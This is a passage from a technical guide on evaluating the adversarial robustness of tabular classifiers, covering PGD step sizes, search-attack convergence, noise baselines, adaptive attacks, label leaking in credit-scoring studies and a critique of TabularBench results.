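The simplest test is to double the number of iterations and see whether the attack succeeds on more rows. Suppose PGD is allowed to move the applicant's features by up to 0.05 but takes ten steps of 0.001, so it can use only a fifth of its budget. It raises her income to $49,000 and lowers her card utilisation to 61%, which gives a probability of default of 0.514, and the lender still refuses her. After 20 steps the probability is 0.498 and she gets the loan.

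Pintor and colleagues also look for unfinished runs in the loss itself. For an attack that raises the loss, let B(t) be the highest loss found by step t. The share of the total progress that came in the last k of n steps is

D = (B(n) − B(n − k)) / (B(n) − B(0)).

With k = 10, they treat a D of 1% or more as a sign that the attack should run longer. If the applicant's loss rose from 0.635 to 0.790 in 90 steps and reached 0.800 at step 100, D would be 0.010 / 0.165, or 6%. For a run of only ten steps, D equals 1 whenever the attack makes any progress, so with the default k, the evaluator has to run CAPGD for longer to find out whether ten iterations were enough. One of the image defences had a robust accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD and 0% under 100.

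Running an attack for longer sometimes makes it succeed on fewer rows. This can happen when the attack returns the last row it visited, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6). They also found it in an attack on a Windows malware detector. For 12% of the programs, that attack found a version that evaded detection but returned one that didn't. Saving the best valid row so far at every model call fixes the problem without changing the attack's code.

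### Why PGD looked weaker than FGSM

PGD can correct its direction after each step, so it should break at least as many rows as FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev found the opposite for their neural network. On UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, the Robustness Index was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM, where lower means a stronger attack. They then reran PGD with five step sizes, using ten steps each time. The middle columns below are calculated from the step size and their nine non-zero budgets, which run from 0.033 to 0.30.

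| Attack | Farthest it can move a feature | Budgets it can use in full | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | the whole budget | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |

PGD becomes stronger than FGSM once its steps are large enough to reach the edge of every perturbation budget. With the original step size of 0.01, ten steps can move an input by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget.

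PGD falls short of the edge at large budgets because ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. The paper wrongly explains the anomaly by saying that these steps add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, and that PGD falls short at small budgets because the projection keeps clipping its steps. Clipping doesn't stop PGD from reaching the edge. At a budget of 0.033, a feature that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on the fourth step, and the projection holds it there.

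Rajhans and Khawarev also say that the step size of 0.01 follows the convention of dividing the largest budget by the number of steps, but that would give 0.03. They describe 0.01 as the weakest setting they tested, although 0.005 was weaker. They attribute the effect to standardised tabular data, but it can occur on any data when the number of steps times the step size is less than ε.

The recommended step size of ε / steps is better than a fixed 0.01 at larger budgets, but the attack can't make up for a step in the wrong direction. At ε = 0.30, it gives ten steps of 0.03. If one of them goes the wrong way, the feature ends up only 0.24 from its original value. A step size of 2ε / steps avoids this, and trying two or three sizes takes little extra time.

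The size of PGD's advantage is less certain than its direction. FGSM has no step size to vary, yet its index on this dataset was 0.692 in the main results and 0.713 in the step-size test. This unexplained difference of 0.021 is more than half of PGD's best advantage over FGSM, 0.039. The paper also says the main results used a sample of 300 rows, but its description of the method says FGSM and PGD ran on the full test set.

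### MOEVA on botnet traffic

Search attacks need the same test. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of MOEVA generations within CAA at ε = 0.5. CAPGD had broken no rows on CTU, so these robust accuracies, in percent, show the effect of MOEVA alone.

| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
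| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

At the default of 100 generations, RLN looked almost as robust as TabTransformer and STG, but only because the search stopped too early. According to the paper's text, longer searches reduced robust accuracy in only four of 20 cases, but its table shows drops of more than one point between 100 and 1,000 generations in 12 of the 20. The default is therefore too short for most of these models.

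TabTransformer and STG hardly moved. TabTransformer's drop of 0.2 points is about one row, if the test used all of the roughly 407 botnet rows in the test set. This leaves at least three possibilities open:

- The networks may be robust to the permitted changes, for example because they rely on features that the attacker can't change. CTU has 324 of these.
- Their outputs may be so flat that every candidate row gets the same probability, which gives MOEVA no basis for choosing between candidates.
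- The search may still be too short. RLN lost only 1.8 points between 50 and 100 generations, then 70 points in the next 100.

TabTransformer is clearly vulnerable at larger budgets, since its robust accuracy fell to 86.5% at ε = 5. STG stayed at 95.3% at that budget, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy until the attack has been checked further. The evaluator could record the lowest botnet probability among the valid candidates in each generation. If it is still falling, the search needs more time. If it never changes, the next step is to give MOEVA the network's raw scores, which can still vary after the probabilities have rounded to 1. Another quick test is to replay the rows that succeeded against RLN and VIME on STG.

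### Seeds agree

Attacks with random starts or random changes should give similar results when only the seed differs. A large spread usually means the search is too short or depends heavily on where it starts. For RLN on CTU, the reported spread was 6.1 points at 200 generations, when robust accuracy was still falling sharply.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that an attack worked, because all the runs may have stopped too early. At 100 generations, RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0%, with a spread of only 0.2 points across runs, but a longer search succeeded on every row.

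The evaluator should also compare which rows the seeds break. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 rows correctly and each of five runs with different seeds breaks 300 of them, so every run gives a robust accuracy of 0.60. If the runs all break the same 300 rows, the per-row worst case is also 0.60. If together they break 420 different rows, the worst case is 0.48. It makes sense to add seeds until the number of different rows broken stops growing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least ten random starting points have worked well on images.

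### Invalid outputs are counted

If the evaluator scores invalid rows as failed attacks, an attack that produces only invalid rows leaves robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy, just as a perfectly robust model would. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to count four outcomes. In this invented example, two attacks each target the 900 rows that a model classifies correctly:

| Outcome | Attack A | Attack B |
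|---|---|---|
| Valid and fools the model | 20 | 20 |
| Invalid but fools the model | 840 | 0 |
| Valid but doesn't fool the model | 30 | 870 |
| Invalid and doesn't fool the model | 10 | 10 |

Robust accuracy is 0.88 under both attacks if the test set has 1,000 rows. Attack A easily finds rows that the model misclassifies, but almost all of them are impossible, so the next step is to improve its constraint handling. Attack B produces valid rows, but the model still classifies them correctly, so either the attack's search is weak or the model is robust to it.

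These counts also help when a search attack beats a gradient attack on a neural network. For image models, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats that result as strong evidence of gradient masking. For tabular models, the gradient attack may instead have found misclassified rows that violated a constraint.

Crashes and missing values should be counted separately. XGBoost still returns a class when a value is missing, so a division by zero inside the attack could produce a row that appears to fool the model.

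### The attack beats noise of the same size

An optimised attack should cause more misclassifications than random changes within the same budget. Nassiri and colleagues tested this on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 features and N-BaIoT with 114. In each of five runs, they drew 1,000 test rows and attacked only those that the model classified correctly. They ran 50 steps of PGD on a copy of the model. If each step moves a feature by the full step size, the steps add up to 4.8ε, so the attack passes the distance test that ten steps of 0.01 failed.

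For the control, they drew one random change per feature, uniformly between −ε and ε, and clipped the result to the same ranges as the attack. The budget ε is in standard deviations. They then subtracted the share of rows that the random changes broke from the share that the attack broke.

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | largest gap 0.380, at ε = 0.20 | largest gap 0.543, at ε = 0.30 |
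| TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05; 0.006 at ε = 0.50 | 0.001 at ε = 0.05; 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | largest gap 0.385, at ε = 0.30 | largest gap 0.520, at ε = 0.10 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL clearly outperformed noise at the smallest budget, but at the largest, noise fooled the model nearly as often. Nassiri and colleagues attribute the attack's high success rate at large budgets to the model's general sensitivity to changes in its input. This is still a risk for whoever runs the model, since an attacker would need to know almost nothing about it.

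A gap near zero can also mean that neither the attack nor the noise worked, so an evaluator should report both success rates. If both are low, the budget may be too small, or a bug in the pipeline may be discarding the changes. If noise does better than the attack, the attack needs fixing.

The control has the same limit ε as the attack, but its uniform noise moves a feature by only ε/2 on average, while PGD tends to push features to the full ε. A control that moved every feature by +ε or −ε at random would match the attack more closely. None of these tests enforced relations between features, so the rates count rows that no real traffic could produce.

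**One draw or many.** If a single draw of noise fools the model on a given row with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent draws does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single noise draw succeeds with probability p = 0.01, at least one of 100 draws succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 succeeds 95% of the time. A search attack keeps the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates, so comparing it with a single draw gives it a large advantage unrelated to how well it searches. A fair baseline tries as many noise draws as the attack makes model calls and counts a row as broken if any draw works.

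On N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of rows, and one draw of noise fooled it on 26.1%. If each draw had a 26.1% chance of fooling the model on every row, four draws would fool it at least once on 1 − 0.739⁴ = 70% of rows, more than the attack did. But that chance probably differs between rows. If noise always worked on 26.1% of rows and never on the rest, a thousand draws would still fool the model on only 26.1%. The single-draw rate is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to run the extra draws.

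The single draw is still a reasonable control for Nassiri and colleagues' question of whether the direction of the change matters. Their attack also submitted only one changed row per original to the real model. But a single draw is too weak a baseline for showing that an attack searches well, or for estimating what a persistent attacker could do with noise.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least 10,000 random draws per example. If none of 10,000 draws fools the model on a row, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a draw will fool it is about 0.03%. On tables with strict relations, the evaluator should repair each draw before querying the model, because otherwise nearly all draws will be invalid. If noise fools the model on rows where the optimised attack failed, those rows are a good place to start looking for the fault in the attack.

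## Testing a defence against attacks it was not trained on

A model trained on rows from one attack may resist that attack but few others. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an image classifier on examples from a one-step attack. At the largest perturbation budget, it correctly classified 73.9% of images altered by the same attack and 1.5% of images altered by a version that repeats the step many times.

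A train-by-test grid makes such gaps visible. Each row is a model with a different defence, and each column is an attack, with an extra column for clean rows. For defence d and attack a, the robust accuracy in a cell is

R(d, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [h_d(a(xᵢ, h_d)) = yᵢ],

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The defended model h_d appears twice because it classifies the attacked row and the attack also uses it to find that row. The evaluator therefore has to run every attack again for every defended model.

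A common shortcut is to attack the undefended model once, store the changed rows and replay them against every defence. This replaces a(xᵢ, h_d) with a(xᵢ, h₀), where h₀ is the undefended model, so the test becomes a transfer attack. In this invented example, the two versions of PGD give very different results:

| Model | Clean | PGD, stored rows | PGD, run again | MOEVA, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
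| No defence | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| PGD training | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

When tested on stored adversarial rows, PGD training appears to improve robust accuracy by 45 points. Rerunning PGD on the trained model reduces the measured gain to 20 points. Against MOEVA, a search attack not used in training, the gain is 10 points. Results on stored rows are still worth reporting in an additional column, since these rows sometimes fool the model where a direct attack fails.

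### Adaptive attacks

Rerunning an attack is enough only if it suits the defended model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define adaptive attacks as those designed to target a specific defence. They examined thirteen published defences for image and audio models and broke all of them, although nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. Many of those papers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

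One of the thirteen, ME-Net, randomly masks part of each image and reconstructs it before classification. The original attack, which estimated the gradient with one random mask per step, reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 50%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 32%. Adversarial training without the masking gave over 40%, so adding the masking weakened the defence. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst examples.

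A lender could create a similar problem by rounding stated incomes to the nearest $5,000 before scoring. Suppose the loan applicant from earlier sections can change only her stated income, by up to $5,000. Her $48,000 becomes $50,000, which gives a probability of default of 0.51, and the lender refuses her. Rounding makes the derivative with respect to her stated income zero, so FGSM doesn't change it. An adaptive attack keeps the rounding when it queries the model but ignores it when it calculates the derivative. It then raises her stated income to $53,000, which the lender rounds to $55,000. The probability falls to 0.46 and she gets the loan.

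Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a defence designed for tabular data. It adds engineered features that satisfy extra constraints on every genuine row. An attack that doesn't know about these constraints will probably violate them. An adaptive test would add the new constraints to the attack's existing ones and recalculate the engineered features after every change.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. A grid of standard attacks is therefore only a minimum test. It comes closest to being sufficient for plain adversarial training, which changes only the network's weights. Defences that add a detector, a random step or preprocessing need an attack designed for them.

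### What recent tabular studies test

Many tabular studies don't test a defence at all. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 studies that tested their attack against no defence, 15 that tested it against one and 4 that tested it against several.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* generates new adversarial rows for each model under test, as a grid requires, but its case study covers only one model, so it doesn't compare defences.

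Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, trained a credit model on PGD examples and reported the defended model's results only under PGD. AUC was as follows:

| Model | Clean AUC | AUC under PGD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| PGD training | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

Training raised both scores by 0.008 and left the drop unchanged, so the model improved slightly overall but remained just as sensitive to the attack. Calibration under attack improved more clearly, with the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates falling from 0.081 to about 0.030.

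Djilani and colleagues use a stronger test for defended foundation models. They attack with both CAPGD and CAA, and give the attacker a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.3 during training.

### The credit-scoring grid

The fullest grid comes from Niewzwaag and colleagues, who used Lending Club data. They trained logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer in six ways: on clean rows only, with one of four attacks, or with a mixture of all four. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. They tested each of the 18 models on clean rows and under each attack, which gives 90 cells. The neural network had these AUCs:

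| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows only | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| Noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training on gradient attacks did not improve robustness to noise. AUC under noise was 0.855 without a defence and 0.852 to 0.854 after training on FGSM, PGD or DeepFool. Training on noise raised it to 0.873, and mixed training raised it to 0.867.

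The paper attributes the weak transfer to the different structure of noise, but the attacks also changed different features. The gradient attacks could change only four numerical features: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and utilisation. Noise could also change the loan's purpose and the postcode. A model might fail under noise just because its training never included a changed postcode. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by applying noise to only the four numerical features.

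Niewzwaag and colleagues also conclude that the neural network and transformer became more robust without losing clean performance. This is nearly true of AUC, which never fell by more than 0.006. Accuracy fell only for the neural network trained on DeepFool, from 0.815 to 0.806. But FGSM training lowered the neural network's recall on defaults, the share of bad loans it catches, from 0.773 to 0.684 on clean rows. Each test fold has about 12,300 defaults, so the lender would miss roughly 1,100 more of them. Accuracy still rose, from 0.815 to 0.848, because the model approved more of the loans that borrowers repaid. Changing the approval threshold could probably recover most of the lost recall, since AUC fell by only 0.004.

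### Scores above the clean score

The transformer had the highest scores in the grid. After FGSM training, its AUC rose from 0.901 on clean rows to 0.980 on FGSM rows, and its recall on defaults rose from 0.684 to 0.944. The attack therefore helped the lender refuse many bad loans it would otherwise have approved.

An attacker can always leave a row unchanged, so **a worst-case score can't exceed the clean score** on the same rows. For example, a loan applicant can submit the original form if the altered one would do worse. When the attacker changes only defaults, the same limit applies to AUC, which is the share of pairs in which a default gets a higher risk score than a repaid loan. Picking the lower-scoring version of each default can't increase that share.

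The simplest correction is to count a default as caught only if the model rejects both the original and the attacked row. For the transformer, this recall is at most 0.684. It is at least 0.684 + 0.944 − 1 = 0.628, because the model missed at most 5.6% of the defaults after the attack.

The limit also reduces the apparent benefit of FGSM training. The last column below replaces each defended model's AUC under FGSM with its clean AUC, which is the highest its worst-case AUC could be.

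| Model | No defence, FGSM test | FGSM training, clean test | FGSM training, FGSM test | Reported gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| Neural network | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Transformer | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.112 | 0.033 |

The problem is widespread in the grid. Twelve of the 18 models had trained on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or the mixture, and they faced gradient attacks in 36 cells. In 28 of these cells, the model's AUC was higher under attack than on clean rows. This never happened under noise, or for the models trained on clean rows or noise.

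**How the attack reveals the label.** The transformer's recall on repaid loans was about 0.886 both on clean test rows and under FGSM. The other models' recall on repaid loans also stayed the same, to three decimals, under every gradient attack. If the attacks had also moved repaid loans towards approval, the models would have approved some that they had wrongly refused, and recall would have risen. The attacks therefore seem to have changed only the defaults, so a model that learns to recognise the change can use it to identify them.

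Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation. Their attacks move the changeable features by a fixed amount, and they say the trained model learns to recognise this shift, which makes attacked defaults easier to separate from repaid loans. The high AUC therefore measures how well the model detects this particular shift, and is little evidence of how the model would handle an applicant who avoids it.

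The shift may also have been very large. The study scales each feature by its range and sets ε to 0.1. The highest income in the raw data is $8,706,582, so a tenth of the range would be about $870,000, while three quarters of borrowers earn $90,000 or less. The study removes implausible values before scaling but doesn't list the cut-offs, so the actual shift was probably smaller. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, for example, the shift would be about $25,000.

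Kurakin and colleagues found a similar effect on images and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained models scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to choose its direction, and its single step produces a pattern simple enough for the model to learn. They recommend using the model's predicted label to choose the direction instead.

In the image experiments, the effect disappeared with attacks that take many steps, presumably because their changes were more varied. It persisted in the credit study, where the PGD-trained transformer had an AUC of 0.976 under PGD. PGD could change only four features there, so it often ends at the same row as FGSM. For logistic regression, every published score is the same under the two attacks.

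Label leaking has another possible cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack did not use true labels. It suggests that in a network trained on one-step examples, a move in the attack's direction can lower the loss. This can happen in the neural network and the transformer, whose loss surfaces are curved so that a large step can go past the peak, but it cannot happen in logistic regression.

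Label leaking can occur even when a model scores lower on attacked data than on clean data. Kurakin and colleagues rechecked an older digit classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, although its error rate was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Counting the rows that the model gets wrong before the attack and right afterwards can help detect leaking. A few such rows are normal, because an attack can overshoot, but a large number means that the attack is helping the model.

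### What logistic regression rules out

Let z be the logistic regression's score for default, with weights wⱼ, so that the lender refuses applicants with z above zero. A targeted FGSM step towards "repay" lowers each changeable feature that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ − ε · sign(wⱼ)

The new score is

z(x′) = z(x) − ε Σ |wⱼ|, summed over the changeable features.

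The sum can't be negative, so no default gets a higher score after the attack. Bad loans that the lender approved stay approved, and it may now approve some that it had refused. Recall on defaults therefore can't rise. Clipping features to their ranges doesn't change this, because it only shortens or cancels a move.

In the published table, the FGSM-trained logistic regression's recall on defaults rises from 0.710 on clean rows to 0.868 on FGSM rows, which means it correctly identifies about 1,950 more defaults per test fold. A targeted FGSM step computed on this model could not have produced this increase.

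The evaluation most likely reused attacked rows generated against another model, perhaps the one trained on clean rows. A reversed sign in the attack code is less likely, because the attack lowered the undefended logistic regression's recall from 0.758 to 0.650.

The loan applicant shows how replayed rows can raise recall. FGSM on the original lender's model moves her income from $48,000 to $53,000 and her utilisation from 62% to 57%. Suppose the lender then trains a second model on stored rows like this one, where defaults have unusually high incomes and low utilisation. The second model might learn

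z = −0.40 + 2 · income − 1 · utilisation,

where −0.40 stands for her other features.

| Row | Income | Utilisation | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $48,000 | 62% | −0.06 | approved |
| Stored FGSM row | $53,000 | 57% | 0.09 | refused |
| FGSM run on the second model | $43,000 | 67% | −0.21 | approved |

The second model misses the default in the original row but catches it in the stored row, so its recall is higher on the stored rows than on clean ones. But an applicant who attacked this model directly would understate her income and get the loan.

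The training examples may have been fixed as well. Kurakin and colleagues generate new examples from the current network at every training step. If logistic regression were trained that way, any large weight on the four changeable features, positive or negative, would increase its loss on attacked defaults. Training would tend to shrink those weights, and rows stored from another model would then have little effect. A rise of 15.8 points suggests that the weights were large and reversed in sign.

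Both conclusions are inferences from the published tables. The code has not been checked, though the paper names a public repository. Checking the conclusions would mean finding which model the code passes to the attack when it creates the training and test rows for a defended model.

The DeepFool result also needs checking, because the undefended logistic regression caught 56.2% of defaults under this attack. On a linear model without range limits, one full DeepFool step on the changeable features is enough to cross the decision boundary, so the attack should get almost every default approved. Range limits could have blocked some of the moves, or the attack may have stopped too early.

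### Which results survive

Of the gradient-attack results, those for undefended models are the safest to rely on. If the attacked rows came from the clean-trained models, then these models were attacked directly. Their scores also move in the expected direction. For example, the neural network's recall on defaults falls from 0.773 to 0.698 under FGSM.

The noise results also remain valid, because the noise is generated without using the model. It makes no difference whether the evaluator generates new noise or reuses the original noise. Training on gradient attacks did not help against noise for any of the three model types.

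The reported transfer between FGSM and PGD is much weaker evidence. If both attacks produce nearly the same rows, a model that withstands one will withstand the other, so the two columns are effectively one test. The gains for models trained on gradient attacks are also uncertain unless someone reruns the attacks on those models.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole study on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform. These are some of the neural network's AUCs:

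| Training | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows only | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
| FGSM | 0.705 | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.697 |
| Noise | 0.709 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| Mixed | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

The Prosper results confirm that undefended models are vulnerable to gradient attacks and that training on noise doesn't fix this. They can't confirm the gains from FGSM training, because the Prosper experiment used the same method and has the same fault, with a higher AUC under FGSM (0.811) than on clean rows (0.705).

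The relative severity of the attacks differed between the two datasets, although the paper says it also carried over. Noise lowered the undefended neural network's AUC more than any other attack on Lending Club but less than any other on Prosper, where the drop was only 0.008. Mixed training therefore had little to recover on Prosper, and raised the network's AUC under noise only from 0.690 to 0.691. It slightly lowered AUC under noise for logistic regression and the transformer. The gain against noise on Lending Club, from 0.855 to 0.867, is therefore a result for one dataset.

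### Mixed training and held-out attacks

Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training when the attacker's method is unknown. Their experiments don't test that case, because the training mixture contained all four attacks used in the test. Under noise, the neural network's AUC was 0.867 after mixed training, which included noise, and 0.873 after training on noise alone. This is evidence that mixed training can keep much of the benefit of training on a single attack in the mixture.

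To test an unknown attack, the evaluator has to leave one out of the mixture. For the credit study, this would mean four more training runs per model type:

| Train on | Test on |
|---|---|
| PGD, DeepFool, noise | FGSM |
| FGSM, DeepFool, noise | PGD |
| FGSM, PGD, noise | DeepFool |
| FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | noise |

The first two runs would show little because FGSM and PGD are so similar on these data. Leaving out a whole attack family makes more sense, for example by training only on gradient attacks and testing with MOEVA or Square Attack. None of the four attacks in the credit study is a search attack, so its grid doesn't show how any of the defences would perform against one.

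The test should also include budgets not used in training. Kurakin and colleagues found that models trained with a single value of ε became robust only to that value, and they recommend drawing ε at random for each training example. The credit study used 0.1 for both training and testing. Repeating the tests at 0.05 and 0.2 would show whether a defended model has learned to resist changes in general or only to recognise a shift of 0.1.

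## Reading a results table in which attacks disagree

Two attacks can disagree about whether a defence helped. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, report these robust accuracies for TabTransformer on URL, the phishing dataset:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| one that ignores the constraints | 82.5% | 57.8% |
| CAA, which respects them | 8.9% | 56.7% |

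After training, robust accuracy falls by 25 points in the top row but rises by 48 in the bottom row. Only the bottom row is a fair test of the defence. Before training, the network caught 8.9% of phishing addresses under CAA, so its true robust accuracy can't have been 82.5%. The attack in the top row probably failed because most of the examples it generated were impossible, and impossible examples count as failed attacks.

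Mistakes like this are easier to avoid if the reader takes the figures in a fixed order:

1. Check clean accuracy on each class separately.
2. Find the per-row worst case, where a row is safe only if every attack fails on it.
3. If the table doesn't give the worst case, use the strongest single attack on each model. This may be a different attack before and after a defence.
4. Compare the changes under each attack family.
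5. Work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Accuracy on the class that nobody attacks

Evaluations on URL, LCLD, CTU and WiDS score only the critical class, so a model that flags every row has a robust accuracy of 100%. Of the 270 models in TabularBench's detailed results, 17 have a robust accuracy of 100%, and all 17 flag every or nearly every row. Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main charts.

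A milder form of the same problem is harder to spot. Suppose the lender refuses applicants above a default probability of 0.44 instead of 0.50. The lowest probability FGSM reached for the loan applicant was 0.45, so she no longer gets the loan. The model hasn't changed, but the lender now refuses more people who would have repaid.

In their study of CAA, Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks on PGD examples and then attacked them with CAA. TabNet had the highest robust accuracy on URL, at 91.8%. Half of the URL rows are phishing, so accuracy on legitimate addresses is twice the overall accuracy minus the share of phishing caught. With the figures from TabularBench, this gives

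2 × 0.700 − 0.994 = 0.406.

The trained TabNet therefore flags 59.4% of legitimate addresses as phishing. The last column of the table below averages robust accuracy on phishing with ordinary accuracy on legitimate addresses. A model that gave every row the same answer would score 50%. The arrows go from results with standard training to results with adversarial training.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Legitimate addresses flagged | Average of both classes |
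|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 4.5% → 59.4% | 53% → 66% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9.4% → 21.9% | 74% → 84% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7.1% → 8.4% | 71% → 81% |
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 5.7% → 7.9% | 52% → 74% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 5.6% → 8.7% | 53% → 74% |

TabNet ranks first on robust accuracy and last on the average. TabTransformer's 48-point gain is much more convincing, because its false alarms rose by only about two points.

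TabNet may still have learned something useful. Its AUC after training is 0.947, so it ranks most phishing addresses above most legitimate ones, and a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. The higher threshold would also reduce robust accuracy by an unknown amount. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of flagging more addresses, the evaluator can lower the undefended network's threshold until it also flags 59.4% of legitimate addresses, then attack it. Only robust accuracy above that control's is evidence that the training helped.

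On LCLD, the credit dataset, TabNet failed in the opposite direction. After adversarial training it predicted that every borrower would repay, so its clean accuracy on bad loans was 0.0%. Its robust accuracy was also 0.0%, but CAA had no correctly classified rows to attack. The undefended RLN also had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, but it correctly classified 68.3% of bad loans before the attack, so its zero does measure the attack's success.

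Overall accuracy would have hidden TabNet's failure. It rose from 65.6% to 79.9%, since about 80% of borrowers repay.

A large rise in clean accuracy on the critical class can also be a warning. On WiDS, the intensive-care data, TabNet's accuracy on patients who died rose from 79.7% to 98.4%, and its robust accuracy from 5.3% to 58.4%. Its overall accuracy was only 10.4%, which means it flagged about 98% of the survivors as well. (TabularBench also prints a recall of 0.750 for this network, but that doesn't fit the accuracy and precision beside it.)

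On LCLD, adversarial training worked most clearly for RLN, raising its robust accuracy from 0.0% to 63.0% while the share of good loans it would refuse rose only from about 37% to 39%. On WiDS, adversarial training did very little for VIME, whose robust accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.1%. VIME's accuracy on both classes barely changed, so the small gain did not come with a large shift in the threshold.

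### What TabularBench found about defences

TabularBench tests whether synthetic training data makes adversarial training work better. It covers five networks, each with standard or adversarial training and with up to six methods of adding data. Five of the methods use a generator, a model that learns the distribution of the training rows and produces new ones. The sixth, Cutmix, combines two rows of the same class by taking half of the features from each.

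Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows. For adversarial training, the attack changes half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones. The test rows are always real, and the main test is CAA at an L2 budget of 0.5.

VIME's results on credit data show how much the extra data can matter. The generators include CTGAN and TVAE. The share of good loans refused can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

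| Training | Bad loans caught, no attack | Robust accuracy | Good loans refused | Average of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0% | 2.4% | 36% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 65.5% | 10.4% | 35% | 38% |
| Adversarial, with Cutmix | 57.0% | 52.9% | 29% | 62% |
| Adversarial, with TVAE | 67.8% | 66.1% | 39% | 64% |
| Adversarial, with CTGAN | 78.9% | 76.8% | 53% | 62% |

CTGAN has the highest robust accuracy, partly because the network rejects more than half of the good loans. TVAE loses little accuracy on either class and raises robust accuracy by 56 points over adversarial training alone. Cutmix catches fewer bad loans than CTGAN but also rejects fewer good ones, and the two tie on accuracy averaged over both classes.

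Several of the benchmark's general conclusions need qualifying:

- **Adversarial training always helps.** The paper says that it improves robust accuracy in all cases. On the four datasets discussed here, robust accuracy fell in 4 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. The largest drops were for STG, from 53.6% to 12.1% on LCLD and from 63.8% to 45.2% on WiDS. The paper's summary table gives 50.3% for the undefended STG on WiDS, but its detailed results and the CAA study both give 63.8%.
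- **Cutmix is often the best augmentation.** The paper counts it as best in 7 of 20 cases. In the detailed results for adversarial training, Cutmix never has the highest robust accuracy.
- **Training without extra data wins in four cases.** Three of these are TabNet on URL, LCLD and WiDS, where the network flags most legitimate addresses, catches no bad loans and flags nearly every survivor. Only STG on URL is a reasonable example.
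- **Clean and robust accuracy go together after adversarial training.** On LCLD, their correlation is 0.76, compared with 0.15 after standard training. Both figures cover only bad loans, so a network that flags more rows tends to score higher on both. Differences in threshold could therefore produce part of the correlation.

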